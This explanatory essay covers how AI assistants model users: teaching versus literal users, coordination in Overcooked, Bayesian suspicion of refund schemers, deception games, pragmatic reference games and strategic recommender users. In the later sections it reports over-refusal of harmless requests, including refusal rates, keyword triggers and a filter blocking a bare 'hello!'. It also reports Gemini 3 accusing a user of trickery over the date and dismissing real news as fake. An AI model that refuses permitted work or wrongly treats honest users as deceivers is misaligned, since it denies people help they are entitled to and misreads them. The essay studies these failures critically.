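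The first result arises partly because two people with opposite but very faint preferences behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts a mistake about a faint preference as a large mistake, even though the person would hardly mind. They also allow for a huge range of possible goals, and acknowledge that a narrower range might avoid some of the problems. An assistant that only has to choose between decaf and ordinary coffee faces a much easier problem than the one their theorems address.

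The kind of error probably matters more than its size. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality made inferences about people's goals far worse than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may head for a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed the larger one further away. An assistant that assumes she merely makes random errors concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the larger one.

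*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies assistants that are wrong about which options a person had. Some of these mistakes are much less harmful than others, and the worst lead the assistant to infer the opposite of what the person wants. The paper suggests deliberately erring towards the safer mistakes. The same reasoning is behind taking people literally by default.

### Partners who expect themselves

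Assistants can also expect too much coordination without an explicit theory of how people teach. Carroll, Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points.

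Some of the paper's AI cooks learned by playing with copies of themselves, and others by playing within a small population of AI cooks. Many successful game-playing systems have learned this way, but mostly in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake only helps. When the payoff is shared, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that expects a perfect opponent plans for 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake, while an AI that expects a perfect partner plans for 8 points and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

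A third kind of cook learned by playing with a program that imitated people, which was built from about 16 recorded games for each kitchen. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one kind of AI partner. The third cook scored significantly higher overall than either of the other two. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the others in the remaining two.

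The cooks that trained with copies of themselves had picked up rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, one cook used only the top pot and stood waiting for its partner to serve soup from it while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks expected everyone to go round in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

These cooks had learned private conventions and expected their partners to share them, much like the robot that expects a red button to mean a blue object. They hadn't overestimated how many steps of reasoning people take, so the theorem about literal and teaching users doesn't apply directly. The problem is similar, though, because the cooks relied on cooperation that people had no reason to provide.

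Training with the imitation helped less with real players than with simulated ones, probably because real players learned to work around their partner's habits. Having a model of people wasn't always enough, either. A cook that planned its moves in detail did well with an exact model of its simulated partner, but it got stuck in loops when the model was slightly inaccurate.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that their self-trained cooks had simply seen too few situations. But *OvercookedV2* (2025) found that this was the main reason such cooks do worse with unfamiliar AI partners than with copies of themselves. Training on a wider range of situations nearly closed the gap.

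Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one cook on many different kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) did this without a population of partners, and its cook scored higher with people than cooks trained with one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. Its cook scored higher with people than the cooks from all the earlier methods compared, in two of the original kitchens that it had never trained on.

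So an assistant may not need an accurate model of people to work well with them, as long as it is trained not to depend on one kind of partner. Overcooked is an easy test of this, though, because all the players want to serve soup and nobody has to work out from a short message which soup the other person would like.

### The case for expecting teaching

When people do teach, taking them literally can lead to more mistakes. Further results from the simulated kitchen of Fisac and colleagues give some idea of how many. With a moderately noisy cook (β = 2.5), the pair made the right dish 70% of the time when the cook taught and the robot expected it, and 38% of the time when the cook didn't teach and the robot didn't expect it. With a perfectly rational cook, the figures were 100% and 71%. Teaching that the robot expected therefore helped the moderately noisy cook's pair about as much as making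 the cook perfectly rational would have.

In their soup example, the cook makes the same moves with both robots, so a robot that looks for teaching can sometimes help without any extra effort from the user. But the simulations include only matched pairs, so we can't calculate the gain or the cost in the break-even formula. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tackles larger assistance games, warns that simulated users of this kind can behave very differently from real people, and that an assistant could do badly with real people if it misunderstands how they communicate.

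Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach. Simple robots may have an advantage because people can more easily predict what they will learn. In the experiment with coloured tiles, accuracy was highest when a literal robot learned from people who were trying to teach it.

The share of users who teach may also depend on the assistant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even research that models people's mistakes has usually assumed that their behaviour stays the same over time. In the block-building task, a user with a literal assistant averages 1.6 points whether she teaches or not, so she has no reason to start. With an assistant that expects teaching, starting to teach would raise her average from 1.2 points to 2. If people notice such differences, counting how many teach a literal assistant will underestimate how many would teach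 one that expects it.

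## When an assistant sees hidden strategies that are not there

A user may word her messages to mislead the assistant rather than to help it understand her. Suppose an online coffee shop tells its assistant to refund customers whose parcels never arrived. A few customers will claim refunds for coffee that did arrive. Their goals differ from the shop's, so the assistant has a reason to ask whether a customer is hiding a plan.

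### How much one request proves

Say 1% of the shop's customers are schemers of this kind. Ben writes that his parcel hasn't come and asks for his money back. In a typical year, 20% of schemers send such a message, but only 2% of honest customers do. Of 10,000 customers, 100 are schemers, and 20 of them write. The other 9,900 are honest, and 198 of them write. The probability that Ben is a schemer is therefore 20 out of 218, or in the terms of Bayes' rule

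(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 9%

A schemer is ten times as likely as an honest customer to send Ben's message, but Ben is still very probably honest because schemers are rare. An assistant that ignored this and started from even odds would put the probability that he is a schemer at 91%. He would probably be a schemer only if schemers were more than 99 times as likely as honest customers to send that message.

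Whether a 9% chance of scheming is enough to refuse him depends on the stakes. About ten honest customers write for every schemer, so refusing them all makes sense only if one false refund does more harm than turning away ten people who lost their coffee. A far smaller probability might justify refusing a request that could get people killed.

*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* describes Truth-Default Theory, which holds that people assume others are telling the truth, and notes that people are generally poor at spotting deception. If most of what we hear is honest, trust is a sensible default even for someone who is bad at catching liars.

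### If schemers imitate honest people

Ben has also ordered from the shop for two years without a complaint. If honest customers are four times as likely as schemers to have that record, the probability that he is a schemer falls from 9% to about 2.5%.

An assistant that assumes deeper reasoning might object that a clever schemer would build up exactly that kind of record first. If it thinks schemers are as likely to have one as honest customers are, the record tells it nothing, and the probability stays at 9%. It can dismiss a polite tone or a plausible explanation in the same way. If schemers copy honest people perfectly, then for any behaviour

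P(behaviour | schemer) = P(behaviour | honest)

The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so the assistant's belief does not change. If a cautious designer had set the prior at 50%, no honest customer could bring the assistant's estimate below that.

But a perfect imitator would also ask for refunds only as often as honest people do, so Ben's request wouldn't count against him either, and the probability would go back to 1%. Suspicion builds up only if the assistant assumes that schemers can fake every reassuring sign but can't hide the incriminating ones. Suppose a long conversation contains ten slightly odd messages, each 1.5 times more likely to come from a schemer, and ten slightly reassuring ones, each 1.5 times more likely to come from an honest customer. Together they should leave the probability at 1%, but an assistant that dismisses the reassuring ones as faked ends up at 37%.

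A schemer wouldn't gain much from perfect imitation, either. Someone who claims refunds exactly as often as honest customers costs the shop no more than they do. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, make the same point about games, where a deceiver can profit only by eventually departing from the behaviour it is copying. This is less comforting when a single answer could do great damage, because an honest person and a dishonest one can ask for the same information in the same words.

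### The buyer who takes the wrong fruit

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates the imitation problem with a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches and then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer has to buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

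The levels in this game start at −1, with a buyer who, like a literal user, never thinks about the seller. The level-0 seller assumes he is watching this kind of buyer. If she walks eight steps for an apple when an orange is two steps away, he concludes that apples are worth at least 8 to her and charges just under that.

A level-1 buyer anticipates this. Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and she values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. If she fetches the orange, she gains 0.5. The seller then charges her about 9 for the next one, so she gains another 0.5. If she takes the apple, she loses 0.5, but if the seller then charges 5 for an orange, she gains 4.5. Taking the apple first leaves her with 4 instead of 1. In the simulations, level-1 buyers took an apple within about two steps, however much they valued apples.

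The level-2 seller knows that every buyer would take a nearby apple, so he learns nothing from that choice and doesn't change his price. But if a buyer walks a long way for an apple, he treats this as very strong evidence that she likes apples, because a buyer who wanted to mislead him would probably have taken the nearby orange. His scepticism works well against level-1 buyers and leaves even a level-3 buyer little room to deceive him, but it makes him ignore useful information from a naive buyer.

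The level-1 buyer reasons about the seller the way a teaching user reasons about an assistant. Alon and colleagues stress that this kind of reasoning leads to deception only when the players' interests conflict. An assistant therefore has to judge both how deeply the user reasons and whether the user's interests conflict with its own. Alon (2026) suggests in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that some excessive suspicion may start when a player mistakes a cooperative task for a competitive one.

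### When scepticism backfires

You wave to a friend in the street and she doesn't wave back. She may not have seen you, she may have seen you and decided to ignore you, or she may have followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses these three readings to show how each added level of reasoning can make an innocent act look more sinister.

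They then simulated players who make this kind of mistake. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver accepts, the two split the money that way, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Some senders make random offers. Others are simple bargainers (level −1), who start by offering nothing, raise the offer after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance. Level-1 senders deceive the receiver by posing as random senders, because there is no point in bargaining with someone whose offers are random. They open with a fairly generous offer and then offer as little as they can.

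| Sender | Level-0 receiver | Level-2 receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Recognises the sender after about 2 rounds | Recognises the sender after about 5 rounds |
| Simple bargainer | Refuses low offers until they improve | Accepts low offers, which never improve |
| Deceiver | Takes the sender for random and accepts low offers | Sees through the act and pushes for more |

The level-2 receiver expects either a deceiver or a random sender, and it does better than the level-0 receiver against the deceiver. It is slow to trust a random sender, because a deceiver would look random too, but this lowers its performance only slightly.

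The level-2 receiver loses much more against the simple bargainer. A deceiver would never open with an offer of nothing, so when the receiver gets one, it concludes that the sender is random and accepts whatever it is offered. Because it never refuses, it never learns that the sender could be influenced, which a single refusal would have shown. Similarly, an assistant that turns down Ben's request never sees what he would have done with its help.

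*Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar pattern in shorter games. But in the later paper's simulations, when the players made more erratic choices, the level-2 receiver still overestimated how deeply a random sender was thinking, but took it for a harmless player who made mistakes. Depth alone wasn't enough to produce the suspicion, which also required the receiver to believe that people mean everything they do. An assistant that allows for haste and typing errors should be less prone to such suspicion.

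These receivers are also more rigid than an assistant needs to be. A level-2 receiver is certain that any sender who isn't random is at level 1, so it can't consider that a strange offer might come from someone simpler. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing this certainty with the cognitive hierarchy's mixture of levels, which would let a receiver consider simpler senders too.

### Too shallow to see the trick

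The level-0 receiver has the opposite problem. In the simulations of Alon and colleagues, deceivers kept between 40% and 70% more than such a receiver expected them to, and the receiver never changed its behaviour. More rounds wouldn't necessarily help, because the receiver considers only senders who don't deceive, so it can only pick the wrong explanation that fits best. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* gives this danger as a reason to measure how deeply language models reason. When people deal with those models, the people may well be the ones reasoning less deeply.

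A shallow reasoner can still notice that something is wrong. A parasite that looks like an ant may get past a colony's guards, but it gives itself away by eating when it should be working. Alon and colleagues gave the level-0 receiver two checks of this kind. One compares the sender's offers with those each familiar type of sender would typically make, and the other compares the receiver's earnings so far with what it should have earned. If no familiar type passes both, the receiver refuses every further offer. Refusing hurts both players, but the sender can foresee it and so has a reason to behave better. With one choice of settings, the checks cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

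Random offers sometimes look odd by chance, so a receiver with strict checks broke off with senders who really were random. This hurt those senders and lowered the receiver's own earnings. No setting of the checks was best against every kind of sender. The strict receiver behaves as if it were paranoid, although it has no theory about what the sender is thinking.

### Refusals without suspicion

Today's AI assistants sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, but a refusal doesn't show that the model suspected the user. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model that refuses to answer may have inferred that the user has bad intentions, or may just have reacted to the word "kill".

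Much of the evidence favours the second explanation. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites several studies that trace over-refusal to particular harmful-sounding words, including one that attributes it entirely to keyword matching. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that models answered more harmless requests when researchers told them to ignore the misleading word or rephrased the request. Neither change gives the model new information about the user's motives, so the refusals probably didn't come mainly from a theory about those motives.

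*AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that listen to speech on spoken requests that sound harmful but are harmless given the background noises. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. The requests were chosen to be confusing, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate for every model. The models had apparently missed part of the situation, which is a different failure from imagining a hidden strategy.

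The two causes are easier to tell apart in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, because its safety filters are separate from the language model. Anthropic reports that the model itself very rarely refuses harmless requests in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. But when a filter detects a sensitive topic, such as biology or cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent set of tests, mostly on science questions, and that another tester recorded refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

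Ordinary users meet the filters less often. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic in which more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes one customer who reported a switch in a session where he had typed only "hello!", a message that seems to give no hint of a scheme.

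People can design a filter to block biology questions without assuming that biologists are dangerous. If one wrong answer could do enough harm, blocking thousands of honest questions may be worth it, by the same weighing of harms and benefits that made refusing Ben a bad idea. Such a filter makes no inferences about users, so better inferences wouldn't fix it. Its designers would have to change which topics it covers or how readily it blocks a question.

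A low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgment either. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic describes a middle course in Claude Sonnet 5, which tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This gives an honest user a chance to explain, but the explanation won't help if the assistant assumes that a dishonest user would give the same one.

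### The wrong year

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 accused a user of a hidden strategy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to the model a day before its release and told it the date. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that it was still 2024. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", in a post quoted by The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025). When he showed it news articles and pictures from 2025, it dismissed them as fakes.

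An assistant can wrongly suspect a user of deception because it is mistaken about the world. Suppose a model assigns a probability of only 0.1% to the year being 2025. It estimates that 1% of users are pranksters, that one prankster in ten would claim it is 2025 whatever the date, and that honest users say so only if it's true. When a user says it is 2025, the probability that he is a prankster rises from 1% to about 50%. If the model had instead assigned a 50% probability to 2025, the probability that he is a prankster would have fallen to 0.2%. The assumptions about pranksters are the same in both cases, so the higher suspicion of an honest user comes from the model's confidence in the wrong date.

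After that, the assistant held on to its mistake because of the imitation argument. It reasoned that a skilled trickster would produce convincing articles, so they proved nothing. A Google search finally settled the matter, because Karpathy couldn't have faked live search results the way he could have faked a screenshot. Like the long walk for an apple, the results were evidence a deceiver would have struggled to produce.

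*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), a post by a newsletter writer, describes a less noticeable case. The writer asked the same model to edit a nonfiction piece about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning showed it deciding to treat the piece as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Without the summary, the writer might not have noticed, because the model carried on with the editing. These anecdotes don't show how often models misjudge people in this way.

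## When people reason about the assistant and it fails to notice

Sometimes a user words her request to suit how she thinks the assistant will read it, but the assistant takes the words at face value. She then gets a sensible answer to a slightly different request. This mistake is harder to spot than wrongly accusing her of trickery, which at least gives her something to object to.

To understand even ordinary requests, a listener has to consider how the speaker chose her words. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, give the example of a bakery that sells apple pie, apple pie with a cinnamon crumb topping, and Black Forest cake. A customer who asks for "apple pie" probably wants the plain one, because someone who wanted the topping would have mentioned it. If the only apple pie that day has a topping, the same order means that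 one. An assistant that considered only the words' literal meaning would find the first order ambiguous and would have to guess or ask.

### Why "blue" means the square

The rational speech act model expresses the baker's reasoning as a calculation. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested the model with games in which a speaker uses one word to pick out one of three objects. For example, the objects might be a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker can say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

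The model starts with a literal listener, who treats every object that fits the word as equally likely:

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "Square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "Circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Next comes a speaker who has this listener in mind and prefers words that fit fewer objects. The probability that she uses a word for an object is

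P(word | object) = (1 / number of objects the word fits) / [sum of the same fraction for every word that fits the object]

For the blue circle, "blue" fits two objects and "circle" fits one, so she says "blue" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1), or one third. For the blue square, both available words fit two objects, so she says "blue" half the time.

The last step is a listener who allows for the speaker's choice. If all three objects are equally likely at the start, this listener hears "blue" and uses Bayes' rule:

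P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 3/5

The literal listener gives the square a probability of 50%, and this one gives it 60%. The difference is small because the speaker is quite careless. She follows the noisy-rational model with β = 1, and a word's value is the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would pick the right object. With β = 3, she would say "blue" for the circle only one time in nine, and the listener would be 82% sure of the square. If she always chose the best word, the listener could be certain that "blue" meant the square.

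The next table compares the literal listener with one who always takes "blue" or "square" to mean the blue square, and shows how often each would pick the right object.

| | Literal listener | Listener who allows for the speaker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker who always picks the best word | 83% | 100% |
| Speaker who picks any word that fits | 67% | 67% |

The literal listener does worse with a careful speaker only when she means the blue square, because no single word identifies it. Even her best choice of word leaves this listener with a 50/50 guess.

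Reading between the lines does no harm here when the speaker is careless, because she is as likely to say "blue" for one blue object as for the other. In the break-even formula, there is a gain and no loss. This holds only if she is equally likely to want either object. If she wants the circle twice as often as the square, two out of three uses of "blue" mean the circle, and a listener who is sure she means the square is usually wrong.

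Frank and Goodman checked each part of the model on a different group of people. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use, and their average bets correlated at 0.98 with the model's predictions. Another group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word the group didn't know. These bets measured how much each object stood out, and Frank and Goodman used them as the model's starting probabilities. The model's predictions then correlated at 0.99 with the bets of 263 listeners who did know the word.

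### The listeners who weren't reasoning

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found a simpler explanation for the 0.99 correlation between Frank and Goodman's model and people's answers than listeners thinking about the speaker. In about a third of Frank and Goodman's games, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, no reasoning could have settled which object the speaker meant. Reasoning about the speaker could identify the object in only about 17%. In their new experiments, a model of a literal listener who favours objects that stand out fitted people's answers as well as the full model did.

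Some people may still have been reasoning. Sikos and colleagues discuss a replication with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. Before hearing a meaningful word, 12% of people expected the speaker to mean the green circle, 30% the green square and 58% the blue circle. Of the listeners who heard "green", 64% chose the green circle, compared with the 12 / (12 + 30), or 29%, who would have chosen it based on these preferences alone.

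After hearing "circle", most people chose the eye-catching blue one, and Sikos and colleagues attributed this to its prominence. But 35% chose the green circle, about twice the 17% expected from prominence alone. Some listeners apparently considered what else the speaker could have said, though far fewer than the original correlation suggested.

Sikos and colleagues found that speakers chose informative words, but listeners rarely took advantage of this. The finding about speakers matters more for an assistant, because its users are the ones choosing the words. It would be a mistake to build an assistant that reads as carelessly as the listeners in these games just because people read that way.

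### How far speakers and listeners go

*Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) used 66 rounds per player to estimate how deeply each one reasoned. The objects were monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves. The speaker could send a picture of a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat or a blue hat, but had no picture for a robot or a scarf.

In the easier puzzles, the message might be a red hat when both a robot and a green monster are wearing one. The robot is the better guess, because a speaker who meant the monster could have sent the green monster instead. A listener can work this out without expecting the speaker to be helpful. A speaker who picks a true message at random always sends the hat for the robot but only half the time for the monster, so the robot is twice as likely.

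That shortcut fails in the harder puzzles. For example, the message is a green monster, but the choices include two green monsters, one in a red hat and one in a blue hat, and a robot in a red hat. Someone sending true messages at random would send the green monster half the time for either monster, so the message would not tell them apart. But a helpful speaker who meant the monster in the blue hat would have sent the blue hat, which fits nothing else, so she must mean the one in the red hat.

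The 51 listeners in the analysis chose correctly in 77% of the easier puzzles and 57% of the harder ones. In matching puzzles for speakers, 50 people chose the best message 82% and 53% of the time. Franke and Degen then estimated how many people were at each level:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 12%: send any true message | 84%: choose the best message for a literal listener | 4%: rely on a listener who reasons about speakers |
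| Listeners | 30%: take the message literally | 56%: allow for a level-0 speaker | 14%: allow for a level-1 speaker |

The level-1 speaker is the counterpart of a teaching user, and the level-2 listener is the counterpart of an assistant that expects teaching.

The averages hid these differences. A model in which every speaker is at level 1 and every listener at level 2 matched the average choices almost perfectly (correlation 0.997), although few of the listeners were at level 2. Franke and Degen compare this to a group in which half the people seek risks and half avoid them, so that the group is neutral about risk on average even though none of its members are.

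People don't always solve these puzzles by reasoning about the speaker, either. In *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, Mayn and Demberg (2023) repeated the listeners' experiment and asked people to explain their choices. For the easier puzzles, more than a quarter of the correct answers came with reasons unrelated to what else the speaker could have sent. Many people had picked the robot because its hat faced the same way as the hat in the message.

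Mayn and Demberg tested how much such accidents mattered by adding pictures for the robot and the scarf, which left the easier puzzles with no logical solution. People who went by resemblance and similar cues still chose the "correct" creature 89% of the time. When coloured shapes replaced the monsters, hardly anyone gave such reasons, and people's explanations matched their estimated levels much better.

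With these cleaner puzzles, more people turn out to be deep readers and fewer fall in the middle. Mayn and Demberg tested 254 listeners this way in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026). According to Duff and colleagues, about 34% of them looked like literal listeners, 26% could solve only the easier puzzles and 40% could solve both kinds. People who did well on logic puzzles and on tests of reading other people's feelings and intentions tended to do better on these puzzles too. The study found no evidence that working memory mattered.

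Even the 40% figure is for people with practice. In studies where each person gets only one puzzle, performance on the harder kind is close to chance. Duff and colleagues think that people start with the simplest way of reading a message and try a more demanding one if the first doesn't give an answer. In their experiment, people who generally kept looking longer for a solution did better at the game. As in Alaoui and Penta's theory, someone who reads a message literally may be able to do more but not think it worth the effort.

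Listeners also adjust to the speaker. *Sources of individual variability* describes an earlier experiment in which people knew that a simple computer program was sending true messages at random. They read its messages literally, even in the easier puzzles, where the robot was still the better guess. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compares children and adults as speakers and reports that the speaker's apparent ability matters too.

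The data suggest that most speakers take one step of reasoning, choosing words that would work for a literal reader. To get the full benefit, an assistant has to go one step further and consider what else the user could have said. Only about 4% of speakers seemed to take a second step and rely on a listener who already looks beyond the literal meaning, which is roughly what Ana does when she leaves out "decaf".

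However, these speakers were sending pictures to strangers, while Ana's order history shows a habit. An assistant shouldn't assume that a new user leaves such gaps on purpose, but it would be foolish to ignore a pattern that has held for thirty orders.

A listener can also infer more from what a speaker leaves out when the unused words would have come to mind easily. Franke and Degen point out that when someone says "I hurt my finger", we assume it wasn't the thumb, because "thumb" is short and obvious. "I hurt my toe" is weaker evidence that it wasn't the big toe. "Decaf" is as short as "coffee", so when a new customer just asks for coffee, the assistant can infer that they probably don't want decaf. It can infer almost nothing about whether they want "medium-ground, in the resealable bag" from the fact that they didn't say so.

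### Hiding a taste from the algorithm

People also adjust what they click, play and skip when they know that a system is learning from it. In the earlier experiments on teaching by demonstration, researchers asked people to teach. Many users of music and video services seem to teach the system without being asked, and some conceal what they like.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose songs at random, so their actions didn't affect which songs it chose during the sessions.

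Half of the people expected personal recommendations at the end. The others thought the researchers were studying what music people like in general. Before the second session, one third learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another third learned that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest learned nothing about the algorithm.

People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought it tracked their listening time rated 6.4. The message about listening time didn't mention ratings, yet people who saw it also rated fewer songs than those who had learned nothing about what the algorithm tracked. Apparently, people rated songs partly to inform the algorithm, and did so less when it seemed pointless.

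The promise of recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more ratings and skip 3 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have spent less time enjoying the music and more time training the player.

One result fits this account less well. If people were trying to improve their recommendations, information about how the algorithm learned should have mattered most to those who were going to receive recommendations, but it didn't. Cen and colleagues suggest that people start out believing that likes matter most and use them more whenever they care about the outcome. That's plausible, but it means people weren't carefully working out the best response to what they had just read.

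The experiment can't show how many people behave this way, because it compares group averages. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on services they use, 28% said they didn't, and the rest gave unclear answers. ChatGPT sorted these answers, and its results varied a lot over ten attempts, so the 47% is only a rough estimate.

One respondent gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted more music like it. Another sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Others browse privately or keep separate accounts. A system that treats every click as a sign of enjoyment will be wrong about the first two people, recording that the first liked the song and that the second didn't.

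A video app gives an example of the second kind of behaviour. Suppose Ana comes across a cat video she would enjoy, worth 1 point to her. If she watches it, the app will make 10 of her next 20 videos about cats. She'd enjoy only two of those before getting bored, while other videos are worth 0.6 points each on average.

| | Now | Next 20 videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches the video | 1 | 2 + 10 × 0.6 = 8 | 9 |
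| She skips it | 0 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 12 |

So she skips it. Now take an app that starts at 50% on whether she likes cat videos, and assumes that people who like them watch 80% of the time and people who don't watch 10% of the time. After one skip, its estimate falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

After a second skip it is below 5%, so the app is now almost certain of something false. The mistake leaves Ana worse off too. The best feed for her would contain two cat videos and 18 others, worth 12.8 points, and she could also have watched the first video, for a total of 13.8 points instead of 12.

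An app could assume that half of the people who like cat videos avoid them on purpose. One skip would then lower its estimate of the chance that a user likes them only to 40%. After ten skips in a row, the estimate would be 59%, higher than at the start. Even people who don't care for cat videos watch one now and then, so ten straight skips suggest that the user is avoiding them on purpose.

But an app that inferred that Ana secretly likes cat videos and then sent her ten would be no better than the first one. She skipped the video because she thought watching it would bring too many more, so the app also has to learn how many she wants.

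### When everyone sends signals

In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users, and nearly 60% reported choosing what to watch partly to influence what TikTok showed them next. One user liked hiking but followed no hikers, and said TikTok didn't know about the interest.

Haupt and colleagues model this as a two-stage game. A platform first shows people a mix of videos and observes what they choose, then picks one kind to recommend. Both the platform and its users want the users to enjoy what they see, so neither has a reason to deceive the other for gain. The platform's only mistake is to assume that people watch whatever they like at the moment.

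In the main example, users belong to a majority or a minority. Both groups like most mainstream videos, say 90% of them. The majority also likes a kind of video that the minority never enjoys, and the minority has a niche of its own. A minority user who watches mainstream videos may be mistaken for a member of the majority and stop getting recommendations for niche videos. If minority users care enough about later recommendations, they stop watching mainstream videos in this example. The platform then infers that they have no interest in mainstream videos, though they would enjoy 90% of them.

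Members of the majority can simply watch what they like, but minority users may sit through niche videos they don't enjoy to make their preferences clearer. Several people in the survey described doing this.

This signalling can help each person and still hurt the group. As more people exaggerate, the platform's estimate of the group's tastes becomes more extreme, and members who don't fit that estimate become harder to recognise. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, a user would do at least as well if the rest of her group stopped exaggerating. Milli and Dragan's ranking doesn't capture this problem because it involves a single user whose signals affect nobody else.

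In the example, the platform could avoid the problem by recommending mainstream videos to everyone. Both groups would enjoy them 90% of the time, and nobody would have anything to hide. Haupt and colleagues also suggest gentler remedies. The platform could promise not to learn from videos that nearly everyone likes, which would work like an automatic private mode. It could also assume that minorities are somewhat larger than they appear, or choose its first recommendations more carefully.

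They also see an advantage in asking people directly, for example with a button for seeing less of something, because people can press it without giving up a video they would enjoy. An assistant that remembers past conversations could offer the same kind of choice. If Ben had been able to mark his aunt's decaf as a one-off, the assistant would have had no reason to think he wanted it again.

### Plans that look like mistakes

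In longer tasks, a user may do something that makes sense only with her next step. For example, a programmer adds a setting to a function just before writing the code that will use it. Until she writes that code, the unused setting makes the program slightly worse, so a coding assistant that tidies up after her deletes it.

The noisy-rational model shows how an assistant could reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose adding the unused setting is worth −1 by itself and leaving the code alone is worth 0. With β at 1, an assistant that considers only this edit expects her to make it 27% of the time, so the edit looks like a slip. But the next edit needs the setting and is worth 5, so the two together are worth 4. An assistant that considers both expects her to start on them 98% of the time.

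So far, this is a mistake about planning depth, because the programmer hasn't thought about the assistant. But she might also add the setting early to show the assistant where she is heading, so that it will prepare the other files. If the assistant deletes the setting in that case, it has misread her plan and also missed what she was trying to tell it.

Users sometimes test an assistant with a question they can already answer. For example, before asking about her mortgage, a user asks how much interest £1,000 earns in a year at 5%. She knows it's £50 and wants to see whether she can trust the assistant with numbers. The assistant gives the right answer but takes her for a beginner and patiently explains percentages.

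Suppose 30% of users are beginners, of whom 20% would ask such a question, and 5% of the rest would ask it as a test. The probability that she's a beginner is then

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 63%

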